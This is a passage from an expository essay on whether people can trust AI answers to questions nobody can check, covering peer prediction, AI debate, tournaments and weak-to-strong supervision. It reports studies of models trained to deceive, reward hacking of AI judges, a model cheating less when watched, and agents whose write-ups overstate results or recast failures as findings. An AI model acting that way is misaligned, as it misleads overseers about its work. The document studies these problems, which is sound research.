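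The rule favours any answer that is more common than people expect, whatever made it common. Suppose a fifth of the respondents believe a false rumour that Pennsylvania has moved its capital to Pittsburgh, and the rest have never heard it. When asked whether Harrisburg is the capital, 20% say no and almost nobody predicted that many, so the rule selects "no". Prelec and colleagues accept that misleading evidence can make the rule fail. They claim only that it gives the best answer given what the respondents know.

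They also suggest using the rule where nobody can verify the answer, as in disputes about history or law. For the intensive-care bed, the rule would work only if more people favoured the younger patient when she ought to get the bed than when she ought not to. A moral realist may believe that people's judgements respond to moral facts in this way, but it is hard to see how anyone could check this. If the votes only reflect how people were brought up, the surprisingly popular answer is just an opinion that is more widespread than people expected.

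Prelec had earlier used the same idea in a payment scheme, the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, to encourage honest answers. It pays people for accurate predictions and for answers that are more common than predicted. In the Philadelphia example, a no voter gains because 33% of people vote no, more than the average prediction of 19%. The scheme is guaranteed to reward honesty only if there are infinitely many participants, so other researchers designed versions for small groups. Schemes that reward people by comparing their reports with other people's are called *peer prediction*.

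### Scoring language models by mutual prediction

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. One participant's answer is the *source*, which the method is scoring, and another's is the *target*. A separate model, the *expert*, estimates how likely the target's answer is, before and after reading the source's answer. The source's score is:

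log P(target's answer given source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

Suppose the expert first gives the target's answer a probability of 10%. If this rises to 40% after the expert reads the source's answer, the source scores log(0.4 / 0.1), or about 1.39. A misleading answer that lowers the probability to 5% would score log(0.05 / 0.1), or about −0.69. The real answers were typically 300 to 1,000 words long, so their probabilities were far smaller than in this example, but the score depends only on the ratio. Each participant acts as both source and target with the others, and its final score is the average of its scores as a source.

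The expert doesn't need to be able to answer the question. A model that can't solve a mathematics problem may still predict one worked solution better after reading another. Qiu and colleagues add that a better-informed participant can also help predict others' mistakes, just as someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where other people will go wrong.

They prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all the participants and experts share a *prior*, meaning that they agree on how likely each combination of the participants' private answers is. In an equilibrium, nobody can expect a higher score by changing only their own behaviour. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score than the honest one, because the average score measures how much information the source's answer carries about the target's. Distorting a private answer can lose some of that information but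 can't add any. The experts also receive a score, which is highest on average when they report the probabilities they believe.

"Honest" here means that a participant reports what it believes. If all the participants believe the same falsehood, they score well by reporting it. Honesty is also not the only way to get the best expected score, because if every participant swapped "yes" and "no" and the experts expected this, the answers would predict one another just as well. This is also why the three judges who usually picked the worse battery plan were indistinguishable from three good ones.

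Models trained on different data won't share a prior exactly. By a second theorem, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium in this case if there are enough participants and experts, all drawn from the same varied population. The number required grows with how much their beliefs can differ.

### What the experiments found

Qiu and colleagues tested the method as a training signal. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher mutual-prediction score. The expert that produced the scores had only 0.135 billion parameters. This training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on grades from an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters. The researchers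 used the answer key only to measure the result.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest participants from ones instructed to deceive. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Mutual prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and it generally worked better as this gap widened. They explain that a weak expert relies heavily on the source's answer because it predicts poorly without it. A misleading answer therefore harms the expert's predictions more, which causes the source to lose more points.

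The scores are noisy on single questions. Depending on the pairing of expert and participant, the honest version of a model outscored the deceptive version on 44% to 81% of questions. Larger experts could also do badly. In one test, the correlation between the scores and the correctness of individual answers was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24, so mutual prediction did worse at that size.

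Performance also depended on the subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method worked best in a subject where people often have other ways to check an answer. Qiu and colleagues suspect that participants' background beliefs differ less in scientific subjects.

With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored below the honest models, but deceivers scored higher when there were two or three of them. With a much smaller expert, honest models usually still scored higher, though the results were mixed when there were three deceivers. Small experts also worked well in another test with three honest and three deceptive models from different families, which suggests that the method does more than reward similarity to the majority.

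### Agreeing on a cheap signal

Suppose the laboratory uses mutual prediction to score the battery judges that follow length instead of quality. The first two models pick the longer plan in 90% and 80% of pairs, so they agree on 74%. Before seeing the first model's choice, an expert gives each plan a 50% chance of being the second model's choice. Afterwards, it gives 74% to the plan that the first model chose. The first model's average score is:

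0.74 × log(0.74 / 0.5) + 0.26 × log(0.26 / 0.5) ≈ 0.12

Two models that picked the better plan in 90% and 80% of pairs would also score 0.12. But a model that always picked the better plan would score zero among judges that choose by length, because its choices would not help predict theirs.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves a general result about this weakness. Its main example is students who grade one another's essays. A student can read an essay carefully, or glance at its length and grammar. If all the others only glance, a careful student spends more time and matches their grades less often.

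Suppose students' glances at the essays agree with one another in exactly the same pattern as their careful grades would. The payments depend only on the reports, so they would be the same for both. Careful reading takes more effort, so every student is better off if they all glance. This proves that any scheme that uses only the reports, without advance knowledge of what patterns to expect in careful grades, will fail in some situations.

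This is consistent with the theorem about honest language models, because the theorem gives each participant only one private answer to report, while a real model can react to surface cues as well as to quality. Internal Coherence Maximization, which looks for labels that a model can predict from one another, is open to the same objection. Using several models helps little if they respond to the same cue or make the same error. For example, the best jury of three in *SLMJury* (2026) was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

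Gao and colleagues recommend spot checks. A trusted teaching assistant grades a few of the essays, and students whose essays come up earn more if they match the assistant's grade. For the rest, they receive a fixed reward. A student will read carefully if the chance of a check is at least:

cost of careful reading / (reward for a careful grade when checked − reward for a careless one)

If a student would give up 1 point to avoid reading carefully, and a checked student earns 10 points on average for a careful grade and 2 for a careless one, checking one essay in eight is enough. Gao and colleagues consider schemes that also give students points for agreeing with one another on the unchecked essays. Under fairly natural assumptions, they prove that none of the schemes they knew of lowers the number of checks needed, and that the added points can raise it. The number can rise because, when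 everyone else only glances at the essays, the points for agreement give a student another reason to do the same.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

In a debate, the judge can examine the models' arguments as well as whether they agree. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two models to argue before a human judge. Each model gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one that said the most true and useful things. Only the winner earns a reward. The proposal relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

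In one of their examples, two models debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. Each reply supplies a fact that might change the judge's mind. The judge hears only the line of argument that the debaters think decisive, not every argument for and against both places.

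Their example of counting prime numbers shows more exactly how a weak judge can settle a hard question. Suppose Alice claims that there are 19 primes between 1 and 64, when there are 18. Bob asks her to give a count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 19, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that count in the same way, and they continue until the range contains a single number. The judge then only has to check whether that number is prime.

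| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 64 | 19 | 18 |
| 33 to 64 | 8 | 7 |
| 49 to 64 | 4 | 3 |
| 49 to 56 | 2 | 1 |
| 49 to 52 | 1 | 0 |
| 49 to 50 | 1 | 0 |
| 49 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to check that Alice's numbers add up and that 49 is 7 × 7. A debate about the first million numbers would take 20 halvings. If Alice's total and counts are all true, Bob can't lead her to a false step.

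Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect debaters, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, which is roughly the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes. The judge must also be able to see the decisive evidence. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

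### How debate has worked in practice

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate, so the early evidence came from simpler games and human debaters, but by 2024 the models were good enough. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes an experiment by Khan and others in which two models read a science fiction story and debated questions about it, with a third model that had not read the story as judge. After the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judge was right 76% of the time, compared with 54% without a debate.

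An earlier experiment with similar questions found no benefit from debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) suggests possible reasons why a later experiment did: the later debates continued until the judge chose to stop, the judge could ask questions, and the judge could not read the story. The last difference matters because debaters who quote a hidden text give the judge new evidence. When judges could already see everything, debate did not consistently beat letting them answer alone.

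Debate has a clearer advantage over *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in several experiments, judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In the version with people, many of the judges' errors happened because the consultant obscured relevant evidence that an opponent would have had a reason to point out.

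In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when debate helps a judge that can see the whole problem. One model attempted programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of the five pairings of debater and judge they tried, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points out of 100, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In the other two, it had no detectable effect.

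Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without testing it. With only five pairings, this explanation is plausible but not established. Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so most of the benefit came from one independent critique. A critic of a program can offer an input that makes the program fail, which the judge can work through, but a critic of a battery plan may have nothing comparable to offer.

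Debate can also affect how a model learns. When developers train a model on an AI judge's scores, it tends to learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called *reward hacking*. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on competition mathematics under a weaker judge. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. Adding a critic trained to argue that the solution was wrong raised the model's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and its accuracy stayed high for much longer. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

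The critic could fool the judge too. When its critiques could be any length, it learned to write very long ones and won almost every debate. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also stopped the critic from explaining some objections properly. Kenton and colleagues think a debater will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it. In a similar experiment by Wells and others, the solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

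*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that people gained more clearly from debate than models did. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy barely changed among people who heard from a single consultant instead, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

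But random guessing would have been right half the time, so 57.6% is still a poor result. A weighted vote among several people did better, at 65.3%. The researchers also asked some participants about a related statement that the debate had not covered. They report that the benefit carried over to that statement, but the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% could easily be due to chance.

With AI judges, the effect depended on the model. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop may be due to chance. When several copies of one model discussed their verdicts, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong one. In panels of different models, a minority with the wrong answer switched more often.

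The style of an argument can also change a verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used jargon, fallacies, extra length or a strong first impression while keeping its evidence largely the same. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study used only manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI model, so an arbitrary change of style might matter less, but a debater trained to win would make the same kind of selection.

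### Flaws that neither side can find

In the dispute about primes, Bob can always tell which half contains the false count. But in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions, with one debater defending a wrong answer. They found that the dishonest debater could often construct a long argument in which neither side could find the mistake, though both knew there must be one. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

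Their simplest illustration uses a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that such a number isn't prime, but it doesn't find the factors. Nobody knows an efficient way to find them, and much of modern encryption relies on that difficulty. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into a lower and an upper range and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong, but he can't tell which range to dispute. If he guesses, she divides that range again, and he soon ends up disputing a range in which her claim is true.

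If Bob explains the quick test to the judge and proves that it works, Alice can reply that his proof must also contain a mistake, though she doesn't know where. The judge now has two long arguments, each with an opponent who says it is flawed but can't point to the flaw. Every step the judge checks in Bob's argument will be correct, but so will almost every step in Alice's. To tell the arguments apart by checking steps, the judge would have to check so many that the debate saves no work.

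Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because Bob could probably persuade the judge that a mistake in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. A dishonest debater can build such an argument by repeatedly choosing a subclaim that sounds reasonable and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After enough repetitions, he either is defending a true claim or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

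Honest arguments can be just as long. Experts often know things from experience that they can't break down into steps a layperson could check. An engineer who has seen many similar battery designs fail may be rightly confident that a new one will fail too. To convince the judge, she might need a long argument from basic chemistry that has little to do with why she believes this, and she might not be able to find a mistake in that argument herself.

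### Making the challenger bet

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest side can win with a realistic amount of computing. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. This avoids the obfuscated arguments problem but gives up much of the advantage of narrowing a dispute.

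Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the narrowing but no longer require the challenger to find the mistake. Alice, the *prover*, defends an answer. Bob, the *estimator*, only has to give probabilities:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims.
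3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. Alice gains points if these imply that his earlier probability was wrong in the direction she named, and loses points if it was wrong in the other direction. A bigger discrepancy is worth more.
4. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the scoring compares Bob's probability with that verdict.

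Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims and both sides know that exactly one is false, but not which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice chooses is probably true, in which case his probability is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the mistake in the same way again, the next probability is off by about 1 point. She therefore gains very little, and Bob can still maintain that the argument fails because he knows one subclaim is false. To win more, Alice would have to know something about where his probabilities are wrong.

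Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice from beating him on average without using vastly more computing power than she does. But the bound in their proof includes a factor of 2^(3n), where n is the number of subclaims. That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so each step should have only a few.

An honest Alice also needs an argument that survives some doubt about its parts. The researchers call an argument *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability of ρ × ε of changing. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the claim is that most of them do. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the risk to the conclusion is at most 4%, however many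 studies there are. In a chain of 100 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 100, and a 1% doubt about each step could be enough to overturn the conclusion.

If the only arguments for a true answer are as fragile as that chain, Alice will lose even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their method can't distinguish a fragile argument that is sound from one that hides a mistake. Their original theorem contained an error in how it defined stability, which three of them later found and corrected. The corrected theorem still assumes that the person's verdicts in the last round are right.

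### The judge's last step

In the dispute about primes, a judge who thinks 49 is prime would declare Alice the winner. Alice can choose which number to count as her extra prime, so she would do well to pick one that many people mistake for a prime. A judge who is right about 99% of numbers could therefore be fooled in nearly every debate by a debater who knows the other 1%. Carro and colleagues mention theoretical work by Voudouris and others showing that a judge's systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win. The work also suggests that a varied jury might help, provided the jurors don't all make the same mistake.

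The laboratory's debate about battery plans might depend on whether early wear predicts how long a cell will last. If the laboratory has tested similar cells to the end of their lives, the director can look up the results. If nobody has, she has no result to check, like someone judging a debate about a coin that nobody has revealed. She would still have learned from the debate which experiment to pay for.

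A debate about the intensive-care bed could expose factual mistakes and contradictions, but it would probably leave open whether age should count for more than order of arrival. The debaters could keep dividing that question into smaller ones without reaching one whose answer the judge can look up. The hospital could instead ask a hundred models and score their answers by mutual prediction. But models that had learned from much the same moral writing would probably predict one another very well, whether or not that writing was right.

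## Carrying trust over from questions that can be checked

A laboratory director choosing between two battery plans may trust a model because it has been right about everything else she could check. This is a simpler reason than debate or mutual prediction can give her. Goldman thought that a track record was the best evidence a novice could have about an expert, and models now have impressive records in mathematics and programming. But the director would be using a record on one kind of question to trust answers to another kind, where the model has no record.

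This works only if whatever makes the model right on the questions people can check also produces its answers to the rest, and works as well there. Right answers support this premise only up to a point. Suppose a hospital thinks, before any testing, that there is a 30% chance that a model reasons well about everything, a 20% chance that it reasons well only about checkable questions, and a 50% chance that it does neither. The model then passes a long and difficult exam, which a model of the last kind would almost certainly fail. The other two possibilities remain in the ratio of 30 to 20, so the hospital should now be 60% confident that the model reasons well about everything, up from 30%. Further exams would leave the figure at 60%, because both remaining kinds of model would pass them.

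The premise could be false for several reasons. Developers can reward right answers only where somebody can recognise them. Elsewhere they mostly reward answers that raters like, which may teach a model to please people instead of working things out. A question may also depend on something that no exam tests, such as how much a patient's age should count. And a model may behave differently during exams. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a very tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less on one task when the prompt mentioned a benchmark.

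### Shulman's tournament

Philosophy is a good place to examine this inference because philosophers have argued for centuries about questions that no experiment settles. In August 2026 the research organisation Forethought published *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

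Part of the argument is that humans already know things they can't check, such as that stars that have moved beyond the edge of the observable universe still exist, and that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with everyone's memories in place. Evolution selected people for having children rather than for getting such questions right, yet it produced a general ability to reason that also works on philosophy. If that happened by accident, developers who aim for philosophical ability should be able to do better.

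A reader commenting at Forethought objects that people believe in the distant stars because of well-tested physics, not armchair reasoning, so the belief goes only a short step beyond what people have checked. The reader thinks ethics also advances through evidence about the world. Evidence can show what a policy does to people, but that may not be enough to decide who should get the intensive-care bed.

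The proposal that Bentham's Bulldog finds most promising comes from Carl Shulman, who writes about the future of advanced AI. It works like this:

1. Build several extremely capable AI systems that follow different rules of reasoning. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases and another to general principles. Some might prefer simple theories, and others theories that fit the data closely.
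2. See which systems do best on checkable questions in mathematics, science and forecasting.
3. Ask the winners the questions that nobody can check, and trust their answers. Combining several winners' views would reduce the influence of any one system's quirks.

Such a tournament would eliminate habits that are bad on every kind of question. A system that is right only 70% of the time when it gives 95% confidence would do badly at forecasting, and there is no reason to expect it to be more careful about ethics.

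But the tournament can only choose between systems whose scores differ. Suppose two systems are identical, except that one starts out convinced that younger patients should come first and the other that nobody should jump a queue. They would tie on every mathematics problem and nearly every forecast. The tournament could also reward a rule that doesn't belong in ethics. A preference for simple theories has served physicists well, so the winner might have a strong one. It might then favour utilitarianism, whose single principle is to produce as much well-being as possible, over a theory with several duties that can conflict. That would be right only if morality is simple in the way physics is, which the tournament doesn't test.

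Bentham's Bulldog raises similar doubts. Reasoning may only make a system's beliefs more coherent, so a system that starts out wrong may end up consistently wrong. In ethics, reaching the right answer may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog replies that advanced systems should at least lack some human biases, such as neglecting the size of a problem because we can't picture it, and that if this plan can't provide assurance, it is hard to see what could. The first reply has some force, but the second doesn't help much, because the best available plan may still not be good enough to rely on.

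Another reader asks why people should only extrapolate from checkable questions, and argues that if the two kinds of question differ in identifiable ways, people should adjust for the differences. Someone replying in the same discussion agrees that the plan needs a supplement, and suggests also testing the systems on philosophical questions where people are already confident of the answer. That would catch a system that defended slavery, but a model trained on human writing could pass by imitating the moral views people hold confidently. The first reader proposes also asking whether a system's rules of reasoning are plausible in themselves. This seems right, though it returns part of the work to the human philosophers whose disagreements made the tournament attractive.

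One commenter predicts that a superintelligent system will reject moral realism, and that philosophers like the essay's author will refuse to believe it. People running a tournament would have to decide beforehand what to do with such a verdict. They will learn little if they accept only answers they already find plausible, but if they accept any answer, they are relying entirely on the premise that good reasoning carries over to questions that can't be checked.

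### A ladder of graders

The essay's other main proposal doesn't need checkable questions. Human philosophers grade AI models on how well they reason, regardless of their conclusions, and developers train the models to earn better grades. Once the models are better philosophers than their human graders, they take over the grading, and each generation then grades the next. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this could work because people can recognise philosophy that is better than their own. Many philosophers can tell that Derek Parfit, who wrote on ethics and personal identity, was exceptionally good, although they couldn't have written his books.

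A reader replies that this is not at all obvious. In mathematics, recognising a good answer is clearly easier than finding one, since a proof checker can recognise a correct proof without being able to discover any. Philosophers can check whether an argument is valid and whether it deals with known objections, but they often disagree about whether its premises are plausible. The ladder also puts much more pressure on their judgement than reading Parfit does, because the models would be trained on their readers' grades, which invites reward hacking.

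More capable models may not be fairer graders, either. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce their bias towards their own work, and could make it worse. A generation of models that favours answers like its own could therefore pass on its style, as well as its skill, to the next generation.

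Small risks at each step add up. Suppose each generation has a 5% chance of starting to reward something that merely resembles good reasoning, and that no later generation notices. The chance of avoiding this for ten generations is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Later graders might correct earlier mistakes, or they might exaggerate them. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes the same regress and asks how developers could ensure that subtle errors in the first systems shrink rather than compound.

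Even a ladder that worked perfectly might not lead to one answer. Bentham's Bulldog considers the possibility that an ideal utilitarian is no better or worse a philosopher than an ideal follower of Kant, who based ethics on duties that hold whatever the consequences. Graders who ignore conclusions would then have no reason to prefer either, and the ladder would keep producing better arguments for both. Bentham's Bulldog suggests building several ladders and trusting the conclusions they share. But ladders that all start from human philosophers and from models trained on much the same books would probably share errors too.

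### Misleading tools and misplaced trust

Forethought is generally enthusiastic about AI tools that help people work out what is true, but it warns of two dangers. One, which it calls *epistemic misalignment*, arises when developers can't measure whether a tool leads people towards the truth. They then have to improve it by some other measure, such as whether users find its answers helpful. The more they do this, the further its answers may drift from the truth, possibly without anyone noticing.

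Forecasting tools are less exposed to this because people can eventually check the forecasts against what happens. Forethought is most worried about conceptual research, such as philosophy, where people are poor judges of whether an idea clarifies something or only feels satisfying. People might use a misleading tool to decide whether digital minds are conscious, and so whether to treat them as having interests.

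The other danger is *trust lock-in*. People adopt tools they trust, and they come to trust tools that many others have adopted. A mediocre tool that arrives early could therefore keep its position, especially if people ask it which tools to trust and it recommends itself. A good record on checkable questions could help it do so, because few users will remember which kinds of question its reputation is based on.

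Forethought recommends making such tools open to outside inspection. An inspector might well discover that a company had tuned its tool to praise the company's products. The inspector would find it much harder to discover that the tool gave slightly too much weight to one side of a moral dispute, because that would require knowing the right weight.

### Does performance carry over?

Experiments give the premise some support. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small language model on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, and a program rewarded it when its final answer matched the answer key. They trained another copy on 5,000 open-ended chat requests, and a second model, trained on human preferences, scored its replies without an answer key.

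| | Before training | Trained on mathematics with a key | Trained on chat without a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems solved | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Programming tasks solved | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Win rate on open-ended requests | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |

Practising mathematics made the model much better at programming, although the problems included almost no programming. It also improved the model's replies to open-ended requests, so a good deal of ability does carry over. But one of the two trained copies won twice as often as the other on open-ended requests, and nobody could have predicted that from their nearly identical scores in mathematics and programming alone.

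The open-ended results call for some caution, because another language model picked the winners and may have shared the preferences of the model that scored the training replies. On a second test of open-ended requests, the gap was 15 percentage points, and adjusting for length and formatting only reduced it to 14.

The research organisation Epoch AI has tested much stronger models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. People grade each result. The score is the share of the requirements for a human employee's work that the result meets, so a model that scores 100% could take over the task.

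In October 2026, the two leading models were close on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that both scored 65% on the hand-graded work. The index was therefore a good guide to the hand-graded results in October, but not a month later, when the models' successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, again roughly tied on it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that Astra averaged 65% on the hand-graded tasks, 17 points below Fable. None of the six models she tested met Epoch's standard for employees on any task.

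In the October study, models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that needed judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it limited their output length so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In the November study, models also preferred their own output to better work by humans. A model that an operator allows to decide when its answer is good enough is therefore likely to stop too early.

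The ranking of models also depends on the tasks. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record on mathematics benchmarks but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, by 164 to 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields from chip design to law, reversing the order Epoch found. The winner of Shulman's tournament might likewise depend on which questions its organisers chose. But these models differ in many ways besides their rules of reasoning, so a tournament that varied only the rules might give steadier results.

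Better models can also make mistakes that are harder to see. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that weaker models miss whole files, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that emerge only from combining several sources. In Owen and Bye (2026), *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, AI agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Their best effort achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, but their write-ups made the results sound better than they were. Epoch could ignore the write-ups because it could measure the improvement, but on a question that nobody can check, people would have only the write-up to go on.

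This evidence comes from work that experts can assess. Performance carries over unevenly even there, which is a reason for caution about questions that experts can't assess, but the evidence doesn't measure how models do on those questions.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

If people are to supervise models more capable than themselves, the models will have to learn from imperfect judgements without copying the mistakes in them. In 2023 Collin Burns and others at OpenAI proposed a way to study this with two models, a weak one in the place of the human and a strong one. They called the hoped-for result *weak-to-strong generalization*. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, describe the usual set-up:

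- The weak supervisor learns from correct labels, and then labels new examples, making some mistakes.
- The strong student learns only from the supervisor's labels.
- For comparison, researchers train another copy of the strong model on correct labels. Its accuracy is called the *ceiling*.

Researchers often report how much of the gap between supervisor and ceiling the student closes:

share recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

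If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered three-quarters of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied all of its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would recover none of it.

Students often outperform their supervisors, probably because the strong model has already learned much of what it needs and even faulty labels are enough to indicate which task it should do. This is encouraging for the ladder of graders, but *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students still fall short of models trained on correct labels.

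Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that the student often did worse than its supervisor when the new questions differed from those in training. They improved the results by using several weak supervisors and learning during training how much to rely on each.

Le and colleagues trained students to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, then tested them on other collections of such judgements. They also tried a remedy that keeps the student's internal calculations close to what they were before training. This gave the best or joint-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons. However, one student trained this way beat its supervisor by 0.33 points on the collection it had learned from and by 4.69 on a second, but scored 2.61 points lower than its supervisor on a third.

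All three collections were about how helpful a reply is, so they were much more alike than a weather forecast and a moral dilemma are. The researchers could see that the student had failed only because they had an answer key for the third collection. Transfer between less similar tasks went wrong in Canavan and colleagues' stress tests, where a probe trained on comparing numbers went on to sort political statements by leaning.

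### Why people trust doctors and judges

People often trust judgements they can't check. A patient may trust her surgeon's view on whether an operation is worth the risk at her age, partly because the surgeon has been right about more ordinary things. A company accepts a judge's reading of an ambiguous contract. If this is reasonable, it may seem unfair to demand more of a model.

Patients can judge a surgeon by more than a record, though. They know roughly how surgeons learn, by studying for years, passing exams and operating under supervision. The surgeon also knows from personal experience what pain and the fear of death are like. The public usually knows much less about a model's training, and even its developers can't list what it learned. Its exam results may also be less informative, if its training text contained the questions.

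Surgeons are also accountable, because they can lose their licences and their patients can sue them. This gives them a reason to be careful and removes some who are careless. A court might hold a company liable for its model's advice, which would give the company a reason to test the model. But a company is unlikely to be sued over an answer that nobody can show to be wrong.

Nobody learns what would have happened to a particular patient without an operation, but over hundreds of cases a surgeon and her colleagues see how similar patients recover. Her advice about whether the risk is worth taking is closely related to questions on which experience regularly corrects her. A model that advised on the same cases and learned from the same results would give us some of the same reason to trust its advice.

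The fact that people obey judges gives little support to the idea that a good record elsewhere makes a human expert accurate on questions that nothing independent can settle. An appeal court can overturn a judge's reading of a contract, but it consists of more judges, and no later event shows how an ambiguous clause should have been read. People accept the ruling largely because someone has to decide, as Hobbes argued, and because the judge must give public reasons and has no stake in the case.

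In some respects, people can examine a model more thoroughly than they can examine any professional. A hospital can give a model 10,000 past cases in an afternoon, then change one detail in each and ask again, without the model remembering its earlier answer. The hospital could soon have better evidence about the model's diagnoses than about its own staff's. But it would still have to judge how far that evidence supports trusting the model's view of which risks are worth taking.

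### Waiting for outcomes

Some judgements can be partly checked against outcomes that arrive later. But the laboratory will see results only for the battery plans it funds, so if it always follows the model's advice, it will never discover a good plan that the model rejected. It could avoid this by funding a few rejected plans chosen at random. A bank could check its model's refusals in the same way, by lending small amounts to a random sample of the people it would normally turn down. The laboratory would lose some money on bad plans, and the bank would lose some on bad loans.

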